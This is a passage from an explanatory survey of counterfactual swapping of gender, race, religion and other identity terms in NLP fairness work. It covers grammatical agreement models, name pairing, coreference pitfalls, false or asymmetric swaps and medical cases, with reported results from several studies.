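The third step is the new part. It uses a Markov random field, a model that gives a probability to each possible combination of labels by multiplying scores for single words and for linked pairs of words. If m is the sequence of labels, T the tree of links between words and p the parts of speech, then

Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ),

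where the product runs over every link in the tree, from word i to word j with link type ℓ. The score ψ is high when two linked words have labels that normally go together, such as a feminine adjective attached to a feminine noun. The model learns these scores from sentences that linguists have already analysed, 14,187 of them for Spanish and 5,241 for Hebrew. The score φᵢ equals a number α greater than 1 if word i keeps its old label, and 1 if the label changes. It discourages unnecessary changes.

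Zmigrod and colleagues set α to about 2.7. To illustrate with invented values, suppose ψ is 0.1 for a masculine article with a feminine noun and 5 for a feminine article with a feminine noun. Keeping "el" then scores 2.7 × 0.1 = 0.27, while changing it to "la" scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the article changes even though α favors keeping it.

The same arithmetic explains a typical failure. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), both nouns refer to one man, so both should change. But nouns joined by "and" often differ in gender, as in "a king and a queen", so ψ does not strongly favor either matching or differing genders. The reward for leaving a word unchanged can then keep "escritor" masculine when "ingeniero" becomes feminine. The model uses only links and parts of speech, so it cannot detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

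### How well the method worked

For the test, native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. Zmigrod and colleagues report that the program's labels had F1 scores of 82% for Spanish and 73% for Hebrew, and that it produced the right word form in 90% of cases for Spanish and 87% for Hebrew. F1 combines precision, the share of the program's changes that were correct, with recall, the share of necessary changes that it made.

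Recall was lower than precision. In Spanish, the simpler of the two versions they tried had a precision of 93% and a recall of 74%, so it missed about a quarter of the necessary changes. In Hebrew it missed more than a third. A set of hand-written agreement rules was slightly more precise but made only about half of the necessary changes in Spanish and 40% in Hebrew. The figures for word forms look better partly because they include words that correctly stayed the same. Even the hand-written Spanish rules got 86% of the forms right.

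Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, and measured stereotyping by comparing the probability of masculine and feminine phrases. Their method reduced it by a factor of 2.5 on average, from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The models were small recurrent networks, long since superseded, but the experiment also shows clearly what ungrammatical training data can teach. These are the log-probabilities that three Spanish models gave to versions of "the good engineer", where a number closer to zero means a more probable phrase:

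| Phrase | Trained on original text | Trained with plain word swaps | Trained with the four-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero bueno (correct) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| La ingeniera buena (correct) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| El ingeniera bueno (wrong) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |
| La ingeniero buena (wrong) | −33.2 | −32.8 | −33.6 |

The gap between the two correct phrases is 3.7 for the original text and 2.0 for the four-step method. For plain swaps, the paper prints 6.2, but its own figures give 3.8. Plain swapping therefore did not reduce this stereotype, and it made the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" the most probable of the four phrases.

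Plain swapping did better on other adjectives. For "the intelligent engineer", it narrowed the gap from 2.95 to 0.82, about as far as the four-step method did. So it can reduce a stereotype even when the swapped sentences are ungrammatical, though Zmigrod and colleagues found that it did so in only some languages. In the engineer example, the model trained on plain swaps rated "El ingeniera …" above the correct "El ingeniero …" with all four adjectives they tried. Across each language as a whole, the four-step method harmed grammar less than plain swapping did, except in Hebrew.

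Naik and colleagues later reused the method to make training data for translation, but had to modify it. In French and Italian, the random field seldom marked articles for change, so they added a rule that any article attached to the chosen noun must change with it. The component that produces word forms often left the noun unchanged, so they replaced that component with a dictionary of nouns and articles. They also wrote rules for contractions, such as changing Spanish "de el" to "del". These fixes were all ordinary grammar rules, which suggests that a learned model and a hand-written list work better together than either does alone.

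A tester who writes the sentences can avoid some of this work. "Ella es …" ("She is …") is not a fair test of which occupation a model associates with women, because the grammar already favours "ingeniera" over "ingeniero". *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) therefore leaves both the subject and the occupation blank in "… trabaja como … en una empresa de tecnología" ("… works as … at a technology company"). The model chooses between two grammatical pairs, "Él" with "ingeniero" and "Ella" with "ingeniera", so the linked words always change together.

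### Translating descriptors

Costa-jussà and colleagues faced the same problem with descriptors for every kind of group. They chose 118 descriptors and three English templates. They had professional translators translate 325 complete sentences, rather than translate each part once and let a program combine them, because languages differ in word order and word forms, and some do not allow a word to be slotted into a fixed sentence. The translators wrote a separate version for each grammatical gender where the language required it. For 15 of the 50 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Japanese, one version was enough.

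A sample in *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) shows how much the form of an identity term can vary between languages. The English question is "What do you think about Hasidic children?" In Spanish, the phrase must be masculine or feminine, and the masculine version is "los niños judíos jasídicos". Estonian has no grammatical gender, but the Estonian translator wrote "children who are Hasids", which replaces the adjective with a noun at the end.

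A swap that concerns only disability in English can introduce gender in another language. "I'm a handicapped person" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but the French is "Je suis handicapé" for a man and "Je suis handicapée" for a woman. "Je suis aveugle" ("I am blind") is the same for both. A tester who compares "handicapé" with "aveugle" is comparing a masculine sentence with one that doesn't mark gender, and should at least run the comparison with both "handicapé" and "handicapée".

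Matching grammatical form matters because models treat masculine and feminine forms differently. Costa-jussà and colleagues tested a translation system that Meta released in 2022, scoring its output by overlap with human translations. When the system translated from English, its output scored about 8 points higher against the masculine reference than against the feminine one. When it translated into English, masculine sentences scored almost 4 points higher, although the correct English was the same for both. It translated "Tengo amigos huérfanos" correctly as "I have friends who are orphans", but turned the feminine "Tengo amigas huérfanas" into "I have friends who are widows".

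Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, made slots work in seven languages besides English. They labeled each slot for gender, number and, where needed, case or formality, and translators supplied every form of each descriptor. In Spanish, "deaf" has four forms ("sordo", "sorda", "sordos" and "sordas"), while "hard-of-hearing" has only one, "con sordera", because a phrase with "con" ("with") doesn't change with gender or number. The program combined only parts whose labels matched and produced about six million sentences.

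The labels describe grammar, and a word's grammatical gender doesn't always match the person's gender. "Persona" is feminine in Spanish whoever it refers to, so a deaf man is "una persona sorda". Correct endings also don't guarantee the correct meaning. To illustrate their procedure, Tan and colleagues translate "working-class friend" as "amigo trabajador" or "amiga trabajadora". The noun and adjective agree in both phrases, but a Spanish reader would normally understand them as "hard-working friend".

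## Pronouns, names and texts about several people

A program can get every pronoun form right and still produce a text that contradicts itself, because several expressions may refer to the same person. Tokpo and Calders found that a list-based program changed "When he was just a kid, Mark had a strong passion for music" to "When she was just a kid, Mark had a strong passion for music". In the original, "he" refers to Mark, but readers of the new sentence will wonder whether Mark is a girl or "she" is somebody else.

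Expressions that refer to the same person, such as "Mark" and a later "he", are coreferent. A swap has to change all of those that indicate gender, including names, pronouns and nouns such as "sister", however far apart they are. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, swapped the gendered words in *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*, and found the story hard to follow when Elizabeth and Tom kept their names but became "he" and "she". In a fairness test, such a contradiction also spoils the comparison, since a model's answer may change because the model has linked a pronoun to the wrong person.

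### Leaving named people alone

Lu and colleagues avoided the contradiction by not swapping gendered words that refer to named people. Their "grammar intervention" uses coreference clusters, which group all the expressions that refer to one person. The program swaps the gendered words in a cluster only if the cluster contains no proper name. "Queen Elizabeth said she was tired" therefore stays the same, while "The queen said she was tired" becomes "The king said he was tired". One of their data sets came with clusters already marked. For most other text, a program has to find the clusters first, and it can make mistakes.

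With this rule, augmentation reduced the measured link between gender and occupation by 66% in one coreference model without reducing its accuracy. In a language model the reduction was only 46%, compared with 85% for plain swapping, probably because the grammar intervention changes less text. Plain swapping also had an advantage in this comparison, because Lu and colleagues measured bias with the same kind of swap. Still, plain swapping worked despite the contradictory sentences, which did not noticeably harm the model's predictions of ordinary text.

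Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *It's All in the Name*, using a text about Tom that continues "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the grammar intervention leaves the sentence unchanged. Augmentation then adds an identical copy to the training data, which strengthens the association between "he" and "executive" that it was meant to weaken.

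The size of the problem depends on how many people in the text have names. Suppose 100 sentences in a collection call an executive "he", none call one "she", and 80 of the 100 are about named men. The copy repeats those 80 and changes the other 20 to "she", so the combined data have 180 sentences with "he" and 20 with "she". The share with "he" falls from 100% to 90%, compared with 50% after a full swap. If all 100 sentences are about named men, the combined data have 200 with "he" and none with "she", which doubles the number of stereotyped examples without changing their share.

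### Pairing names

The alternative in *It's All in the Name* is to swap first names too. The method has five steps.

1. Take the 2,500 most common names of each gender from US Social Security records, which cover births since 1879. For each name, count the people of its main gender and the people of the other gender.
2. Pair each male name with a female name that has similar counts.
3. Add the 2,500 pairs to the list of gendered words.
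4. Use named entity recognition, software that finds names in running text, to tell the woman Rose from the flower. Amber and Mark need the same check.
5. For each document, swap either all the listed terms or none, with a probability of 0.5.

The second step treats a name's two counts as a point on a graph, v. If π is a rule that gives each male name m its own female partner, the program looks for the π that minimises the total distance between partners:

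Σ ‖v(m) − v(π(m))‖, summed over all 2,500 male names.

This is a bipartite matching problem, so called because every link joins a member of one set to a member of another. A standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, finds the best solution without trying every combination.

The two counts show how common a name is and how strongly it indicates gender, and the pairing has to use both. Matching on frequency alone might pair John with Taylor, which both men and women use. A man called Taylor would then become John, so he would have a male name but female pronouns. Matching on gender-specificity alone might pair the very common James with the rare Sybil. Most of the Sybils in the new text would then be former Jameses, and a model could learn to associate "Sybil" with masculine contexts.

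The program changes all the gendered words and names in a document together, so it doesn't need to work out which expressions refer to the same person. This is also why it makes one random choice per document. Görge and colleagues choose sentence by sentence, so a person could be "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next.

The researchers replaced documents instead of adding copies, a method they call counterfactual data substitution. They preferred it because duplication gives a text unnatural statistics. Almost every word occurs an even number of times, and hardly any occur just once, whereas many words in natural text do. They did not know how much this would affect a model.

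Name pairing still leaves errors, since the program that produced "she" and "Mark" already used it. Tokpo and Calders attribute that error to a gap in the list, but Mark is a common name, and because it is also an ordinary word, the entity recogniser may have missed it instead.

Nicknames are also difficult because the official records do not show which nickname belongs to which name. Elizabeth Bennet is also called Eliza, Lizzie and Lizzy, and a program that pairs each name separately could give her four unrelated male names. Draelos chose Theodore, Theo, Teddie and Teddy by hand. Choosing names by hand is feasible for one novel, though *Pride and Prejudice* alone has more than fifty named characters.

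### Results on Gigaword and Wikipedia

The researchers behind *It's All in the Name* trained word embeddings on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a large collection of news text. They then used an association test to check whether, for example, words for mathematics were closer to male words than words for art were. For each word w, let s(w) be its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. The test result is

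d = (mean of s over mathematics words − mean of s over art words) / standard deviation of s over both sets.

A value of 0 means no difference, and a higher positive value means a stronger stereotype. A second test compared science with the arts.

| Training text | Gigaword: maths and art | Gigaword: science and arts | Wikipedia: maths and art | Wikipedia: science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
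| Plain swaps added | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Swaps added, named people left alone | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Swaps added, names paired | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Half the documents swapped, names paired | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

Leaving named people alone did little to weaken the stereotypes, as the objection predicts, but it also did little to strengthen them. Only the value for science and the arts on Wikipedia rose, and plain swapping raised it more. Name pairing removed most of the measured bias on Gigaword, but much less on Wikipedia.

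A third test, on careers and family, used first names to represent the two genders. Pairing names and swapping half the documents reduced d from 1.74 to 1.45 on Gigaword, while plain swapping raised it to 1.79. On Wikipedia, the researchers could not distinguish the results of the swapping methods.

They also looked for indirect bias, which links words that have no gender of their own. "Football" and "business", for instance, may end up close together because both occur near words for men. They clustered the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender in the original embeddings and measured the clusters' purity, which is 1 if they perfectly separate masculine-associated words from feminine-associated ones. The original embeddings had a purity close to 1. Pairing names and swapping half the documents reduced purity by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia, an average of 49%.

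The longer word list cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers used the same names with a rival method, which removes a "gender direction" from finished embeddings, purity fell by only 11% and 1%. But much of the gender information remained after even the best treatment. On Wikipedia, a classifier still correctly identified whether a word had originally been masculine or feminine in 88.9% of cases.

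Word embeddings of this kind, now outdated, represent a word by the same numbers wherever it occurs, while current language models compute a new representation for each context. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much name pairing would help a current model, but mismatched names and pronouns still make a text inconsistent.

### Texts about two people

When a text mentions two people, the tester must decide whether to change both or only one. Take the sentence "Emma called her sister because she was ill". Either woman could be the one who was ill, and some of the swapped versions depend on which it was:

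| Who changes | If Emma was ill | If her sister was ill |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Jack called his brother because he was ill. | Jack called his brother because he was ill. |
| Emma only | Jack called his sister because he was ill. | Jack called his sister because she was ill. |
| The sister only | Emma called her brother because she was ill. | Emma called her brother because he was ill. |

A word list that includes names can produce the first row, because every gendered word changes. For the other rows, the program has to identify whom "she" refers to. If it picks the wrong person, the sentence is still grammatical, but a different person is ill.

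Changing only one person's gender also removes the original sentence's ambiguity, because every version made this way has only one natural reading. If a model answers a question about the swapped sentence differently, the reason may be the lost ambiguity rather than the change of gender.

The reverse can happen too. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to change the speaker of a sentence while preserving everyone else's gender. In its example, the speaker claims to deserve payment from a boss "because I keep her house clean daily". In the version with a man, "he keeps her house clean daily" clearly refers to the boss's house. In the version with a woman, "she keeps her house clean daily" could also mean that she cleans her own house, which would give her less reason to expect payment. A harsher judgment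 of her claim may therefore reflect only that reading of the sentence.

Qian and colleagues also had their writers change one person at a time. They ruled out changing "her mother" to "his father", because allowing several changes at once would have multiplied the number of versions. In a passage about Queen Victoria, her mother and her husband Albert, the writer had to make Victoria a man. The writer correctly changed "her mother" to "his mother" but kept "her" in "Victor often refused to see her", where it refers to the mother. Albert stayed a man, so he became King Victor's husband.

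Swapping everyone's gender keeps the couple a man and a woman. It is also a simpler instruction, and researchers still use it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of medical advice, prompts a model to exchange all male and female indicators in a patient's record, including "mother" and "father". The rule-based swap that Demir and colleagues use in training also changes words for people other than the subject, but it leaves names unchanged.

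Even when a program swaps the gender of everyone in a text, replacing "his" with "her" instead of "hers" can change what one person does to another. Draelos's program turned "Daisy put her arm through his abruptly" into "David put his arm through her abruptly", which describes a gruesome injury instead of a friendly gesture.

Whether a swap changes one person's gender or everyone's can decide the result of a test. For *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each post involved the writer and one other person. The researchers had a language model rewrite every post in all four combinations of gender, then asked four models for a verdict. Making the writer a woman reduced the odds that a model would blame the writer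 by 9% to 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

A test that changed both people at once would mix these effects. The researchers fitted a model of the form

log-odds of blame = β₀ + β₁ (writer is a woman) + β₂ (other person is a woman) + β₃ (both are women),

with an adjustment for how blameworthy each post was to begin with. For GPT-5 mini, β₁ was −0.43, β₂ was 2.22 and β₃ was −0.01. If both people are men and the program makes both women, the log-odds change by −0.43 + 2.22 − 0.01 = 1.78, which multiplies the odds of blame by about 6. If a man is writing about a woman and the program exchanges their genders, the change is −0.43 − 2.22 = −2.65, which divides the odds by about 14. Neither result would reveal that most of the effect comes from the gender of the person whom the model was not asked to judge.

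Changing only the writer's gender may be harder for a model to detect than changing only the other person's, because the text mostly refers to the writer as "I", which has no gender, but repeatedly refers to the other person as "he" or "she". This could explain some of the difference between the two effects.

Romantic partners complicate the comparison further, because changing one partner's gender turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romantic partners. The other person's gender had a smaller effect in these posts, but it still multiplied the odds of blame by about 2 to 4 in all four models.

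### What else a name changes

Swapping a name can also change a person's apparent age, ethnicity or class. *It's All in the Name* matches names by gender and total use since 1879, but not by when they were popular. In one biography that Tokpo and Calders examined, its method replaced Ryan with Shirley, which was popular in the United States in the 1930s, decades before Ryan, so a reader may picture a much older person. The method also doesn't match names by ethnicity, so it may replace a name common among Black Americans with one common among white Americans.

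In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 answers, gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. The models chose older, more popular and white names more often, although the results varied greatly by sentence. A tester who swaps Ryan for Shirley could therefore wrongly attribute the resulting difference to gender.

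Names are also a common way to signal race without stating it, but they can signal class too. *AgentFairBench* (2026) had four models rate the names in its test. All four identified the intended race every time. One model also rated 93% of the names associated with Black Americans as lower in status, while another rated none of them that way. No model rated a name associated with white Americans as lower in status. For at least some models, then, swapping these names changes both race and apparent class, and the test cannot show which change caused a different answer.

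One precaution is to choose the new name from the same ethnic group. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) did this in a test of how models rate the urgency of emergency patients, and also changed gender and name separately. One version turned "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and another replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 11.0% of cases when only the gender changed, 9.9% when only the name changed, and 12.0% when both changed.

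Most of these rating changes were probably random variation, because the model also gave different ratings in 11.9% of pairs after the researchers had removed name, age and gender, which should have left the two texts identical. The flip rates are therefore weak evidence that a new name matters almost as much as a new gender. The direction of the changes is more informative. When both name and gender changed, the woman received the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. When only the gender changed, the ratio was 1.57, and with all identifying details removed it was 1.00. So a matching name seems to have strengthened the effect of gender in this model.

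Swapping one woman's name for another's is a useful control because it shows how much a model reacts to a new name when the gender stays the same. *Counter-GAP* (2023) applies this idea to coreference, using sets of four texts to separate inconsistency within a gender from inconsistency between genders. A tester can also signal the group with a word such as "woman" instead of a female name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an analysis by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Even the direction of the measured bias could depend on the signal, so a result from names may not hold for pronouns or explicit group labels.

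## Swaps that make a text absurd, false or differently labelled

A swapped text can be grammatical, with every name and pronoun in agreement, and still make a comparison with the original misleading. A word may take on a sense the writer never meant. The text may state something false, keep details that fit only the old group, or name a group that people seldom name. Even when nothing is wrong with the new text, its correct label may differ from the original's.

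### Words in the wrong sense

Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, attribute the "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy" to polysemy, where one word has several senses. A bachelor can be an unmarried man or the holder of a first degree, and "spinster" is a counterpart only for the unmarried man. A word list stores spellings rather than senses, so pairing "bachelor" with "spinster" corrupts the names of academic degrees, while leaving the pair out turns "He is a bachelor" into "She is a bachelor".

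Colour words cause errors that are harder to spot. "She wore a black dress" may become "She wore an Asian dress", which is an ordinary remark about clothes. It may also become "She wore a white dress", which mentions no group. Pairs like the second make a biased model look fairer than it is. Suppose a classifier's score changes by 0.30 when the swapped word describes a person and not at all when it describes a thing. If 60 of 100 pairs are about things, the average change is 0.12.

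### False statements

Qian and colleagues had a writer turn Queen Victoria into King Victor in one passage, which made it false in two ways. Most readers will notice that Britain never had a King Victor. The original also says that social convention required Victoria, as an unmarried young woman, to live with her mother. The rewrite applies this convention to an unmarried young man, so it misreports how Victorian society treated the sexes.

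Sentences about discrimination are especially easy to falsify by swapping identity terms. "American women won the right to vote nationwide in 1920" becomes "American men won the right to vote nationwide in 1920". The new sentence is grammatical and each word has its intended sense, but it no longer reflects the exclusion that the original was about.

Swapping race can make a text just as false. Another passage in the same data describes the Battle of Bannockburn, which Scotland and England fought in 1314. A writer who had to change "Scots" to African Americans produced "an African American knight" who deserts the English camp. This is false because the battle took place almost two centuries before Columbus crossed the Atlantic.

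Swapping gender in a sentence about pregnancy or diseases of the reproductive organs may make it unusual rather than false. "He is 30 weeks pregnant" can be true of a transgender man, but a reader will infer that he is transgender, and would not infer this about the woman in "She is 30 weeks pregnant". The pair therefore differs in more than gender. Young and Matthews did not swap gender in 22 patient descriptions because the emergency cases involved pregnancy or testicular, ovarian, prostate or cervical complaints. Qian and colleagues kept passages in which a person's gender had changed but the body parts had not, so as not to exclude transgender people. Some of their annotators and early readers had asked about these passages, which seemed to be rare.

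### Whether false facts matter

Qian and colleagues defend inventing history, writing that researchers have no strict obligation to reproduce the world as it is and may describe a past in which the first person on the moon was nonbinary. They want to break the statistical links between groups and roles, and many of those links come from true statements. For example, every American president so far has been a man, so a program that kept to the facts could never refer to a real one as "she".

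They also advise against using the method on data for misinformation detection, where it matters who a person really was. For such tasks, they suggest software that recognises well-known people and leaves them unchanged. That would preserve the facts but, like Lu and colleagues' rule about named people, it would also leave stereotyped sentences about real men in the data.

Some false statements are also offensive. Four experts checked 300 of the rewritten passages for factual changes that affected a historically marginalised group and had offended annotators. They estimate that 5.7% of the data has this fault, or about 17 passages in the sample and 5,600 in the whole collection.

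Medical fairness tests usually take the stricter view. *MEDEQUALQA*'s gender-swap prompt tells the rewriting model to exchange pronouns and titles, but not to change "medical facts, numbers, diagnoses, or options". This rule is sensible for a case such as a broken collarbone, but it gives no guidance when the patient's sex is itself one of the medical facts.

How much harm a false statement does depends on the task. The passage about Victoria comes with a question about whom she complained to, and the answer, Lord Melbourne, is the same for King Victor. A reading test can therefore use the pair, although a model that knows about Queen Victoria may do worse on the new version because it is unfamiliar. A tester can avoid this problem by swapping only private or fictional people. There is little evidence on whether false statements do harm in training. Qian and colleagues' model did about as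 well as an ordinary one on six language tasks after training on altered text, but none of the six requires recalling historical facts.

### Details that still point to the old group

Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church", whose counterpart is "Jews go to temple". A list that contains only the names of groups produces "Jews go to church". Replacing the group's name with a neutral placeholder also fails, because "church" still reveals the religion. If a model's output depends on both "Christians" and "church", a tester who swaps only the group's name measures only part of the effect.

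Online comments contain clues to identity that few list authors would think of. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) quotes a comment that recommends "JPFO" and explains that the letters stand for "Jews for the Preservation of Firearms". Changing "Jews" to "Christians" would leave an acronym that no longer matches the name. In another comment, the writer asks whether the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia or Qatar is influencing a politician. Changing "Muslim" to "Christian" would invent a Christian Brotherhood and list it beside two Muslim countries.

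Adding the clues to the list can fix some sentences but damage others. An entry that links "church" to "synagogue" would repair "Jews go to church" but also turn "the separation of church and state" into "the separation of synagogue and state".

Some clues to a person's religion have no exact counterpart in another religion. Fryer and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite a comment about Muslim women and headscarves so that it was no longer about Muslims. The model changed "headscarves" to "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man". The result is coherent because men traditionally wear yarmulkes, but the two comments now differ in gender as well as religion. "Jewish woman" with "headscarves" would have kept the gender the same, and some married Orthodox women cover their hair with a scarf, but a reader might still think of Muslims first.

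Nor should a swap change every word that people associate with a group. Qian and colleagues leave "doctor" and "pink" alone when they change a person's gender, because the swap is meant to weaken such associations. A doctor can be of any gender, but a church is by definition a Christian place of worship, so "church" should change with the religion. Headscarves fall in between, since many Muslim women do not wear one and many other women do. Whether to change them depends on what the test is for. A tester who wants to know how a model treats the word "Muslim" should leave the headscarf in both versions, while one who wants to compare typical comments about two religions should look for a counterpart.

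### Groups that usually go unnamed

Writers specify "transgender athletes" but usually call other athletes just "athletes". Linguists call the form with the extra label marked. If a program replaces "transgender" with "cisgender", which means not transgender, the result is accurate but odd. Fryer and colleagues point out that "cisgender athletes" still implies a discussion of transgender people, because writers rarely use "cisgender" in any other context.

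They tried such replacements on 20 comments for each of several topics and judged whether the new comments still referred to the original topic. After the program changed "gay" to "straight", 92% of the rated comments no longer referred to sexual orientation. For comments about transgender people, the figure was 42%. The samples are tiny, and part of the difference may come from words such as "transition", which the program left unchanged. But the result fits the idea that "straight" is a more everyday word than "cisgender".

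Deleting the label avoids the odd phrase but changes the comparison. "Transgender athletes deserve privacy" becomes "Athletes deserve privacy", which sounds natural but includes transgender athletes. A tester can learn more by scoring the sentence with "transgender athletes", "cisgender athletes" and "athletes". If the first two versions get nearly the same toxicity score and the third gets a much lower one, the classifier is probably reacting to the subject of gender identity rather than to one group.

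### Pairs that need different answers

Asymmetric counterfactuals, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", contain no errors, but their right answers differ. Garg and colleagues therefore exclude them from their fairness condition. If y(x) is the right answer for a text x, the condition should apply only to

Φₛ(x) = {x′ in Φ(x) : y(x′) = y(x)},

the swapped versions with the same right answer as the original. The difficulty is that nobody knows y(x′) in advance. People have labelled the original comments, but a list of 50 terms can produce 49 new versions of each one, and no one has labelled those.

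Ignoring the problem can harm the group under attack. Suppose a classifier must give the same score to all 50 versions of "That's so …", and only one version is an insult. With the usual loss function, the best-fitting score is the share of insults, 1/50 = 0.02. A website that hides comments scoring above 0.5 would then leave "That's so gay" visible, and only gay readers would lose protection from an insult.

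Garg and colleagues found some of this harm in their own results. They compared an ordinary classifier with one they had trained to score swapped versions alike. The fairer classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. It also caught 20 comments that the ordinary one had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals. Asymmetry therefore explains about a third of the newly missed comments. The other 56 would presumably have been just as toxic about another group, and the classifier should have caught them.

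Whether a pair is asymmetric can depend on the definition of hate speech. Qian and colleagues note that some definitions cover only attacks on minoritised groups, while others cover attacks on any legally protected category, such as sex. If a program rewrites a hateful post about women to be about men, the post may stop being hate speech under the narrower definition but not under the broader one. A tester has to know which definition the data's labellers used.

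Whether a swapped sentence should keep its label can also depend on the task. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) criticises a well-known benchmark that inserts every group into every stereotype. Its sentences include "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and the same sentence about Asians. A toxicity classifier should flag both, since both would shut a group out of science. But only the sentence about women expresses a common stereotype, and the one about Asians may contradict one, so a test that counts how many stereotypes a model agrees with should not count them alike. Wang also gives the example of "articulate", which can be a subtle insult when said of a Black person but is unlikely to be one when said of someone from another marginalised group.

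### Requiring equality only for non-toxic comments

To avoid asymmetric pairs without labelling every swapped comment, Garg and colleagues concentrated on comments that people had labelled non-toxic and reported the toxic ones separately. They give two reasons for expecting fewer asymmetric pairs among the non-toxic comments.

One reason concerns comments that are toxic only because they attack a vulnerable group. A sentence might be toxic with just one of 50 identity terms. If the original contains one of the 49 harmless terms, 48 of its 49 swapped versions are also harmless, so 98% of its pairs should receive equal scores. If the original contains the term that makes the sentence toxic, all 49 swapped versions are harmless, so none of its pairs should receive equal scores. The other reason is that people who repeat a stereotype usually name the group it is about, so the toxic version is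 more likely to be the original than the result of a swap.

The arithmetic holds only if few terms make the sentence toxic and the list offers many alternatives. If 10 of the 50 terms make it toxic, the share of equal pairs for a harmless original falls to 39 out of 49, or 80%. If a list gives each term a single counterpart, there are no other pairs to outweigh a bad one. Garg and colleagues mention "black power", a slogan of the American civil rights era, which can occur in a harmless comment. A list that pairs "black" with "white" turns it into "white power", a white supremacist slogan. The comment's only counterfactual is then asymmetric, and it passes the filter because the original is non-toxic.

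Changing "black power" to "white power" also runs against the expectation about what people write, because the original is harmless and the swap makes it toxic. This can happen whenever members of a minority express pride in words that would sound like a claim to supremacy if the majority used them.

Leaving out toxic comments also removes useful test cases. "I hate all gay people" and "I hate all straight people" are both toxic, and a tester may want to know whether a classifier catches both. Garg and colleagues covered such cases with artificial sentences whose toxicity does not depend on the group. On average, their ordinary classifier's scores differed by 0.061 between versions of the toxic sentences and by 0.180 between versions of the non-toxic ones.

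The rule worked less well in training. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier to score different versions of a comment equally only if the comment was non-toxic, hoping it would still distinguish between groups in toxic comments. But the average difference between versions of toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training at the same strength on pairs from all comments lowered it to 0.010, so the restriction preserved very little of the difference.

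This happened because the training made the classifier's representations of identity terms more alike. Their average cosine similarity was 0.25 before the fairness training and 0.81 after a stronger version of it on non-toxic pairs, where 1 means that the representations point in the same direction. The classifier had learned to treat "gay" and "straight" as almost the same word, and it used the same representations in toxic comments. Current models may be better at separating toxic from non-toxic comments because their representations depend on context, but the experiment shows that choosing non-toxic pairs does not by itself confine the effect to non-toxic text.

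Fryer and colleagues later also started only from non-toxic comments, since many toxic ones were toxic only because of a slur and often became harmless when it was replaced. In *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020) instead discarded swaps that made a sentence less probable, such as replacing "Muslim" with "Jew" in a hateful sentence about terrorism. Their classifier still gave nearly equal scores to different versions of stereotyped sentences.

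### When a patient's sex changes the answer

Medicine has asymmetric pairs that do not depend on anyone's values. Suppose a model has to classify a patient as anaemic or not, and a blood test shows 125 grams of haemoglobin per litre. Anaemia is usually diagnosed below 130 in adult men and below 120 in adult women who are not pregnant, so the right answer is yes for a man and no for a woman. A model that gives the same answer for both patients passes a test of equal treatment but is wrong about one of them.

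Treatment can differ too. If a 25-year-old woman has severe pain in the lower abdomen, a doctor should normally order a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can be fatal. If a man has the same pain, the doctor should check for a twisted testicle, which requires surgery within hours. Both descriptions are plausible, as with the haemoglobin result, so a rule that excludes only implausible swaps would keep both pairs. A tester who uses such cases needs a separate correct answer for each sex.

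*Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) gives reason for caution about using a language model to pick out the cases in which sex matters. The study told each model to answer as a man, a woman or someone of unspecified gender, then asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to a case and whether it was necessary. Anything necessary must also be relevant, but GPT-4.1 with an unspecified gender called the patient's gender relevant in 20% of infectious disease cases and necessary in 40%. In neurology, the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B called it relevant in no cases when answering as a woman and in a third when answering as a man. Both models are now old and, judging by the percentages, there were probably only a handful of cases per specialty, but the inconsistency shows why a clinician should check the labels.

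### Difference awareness

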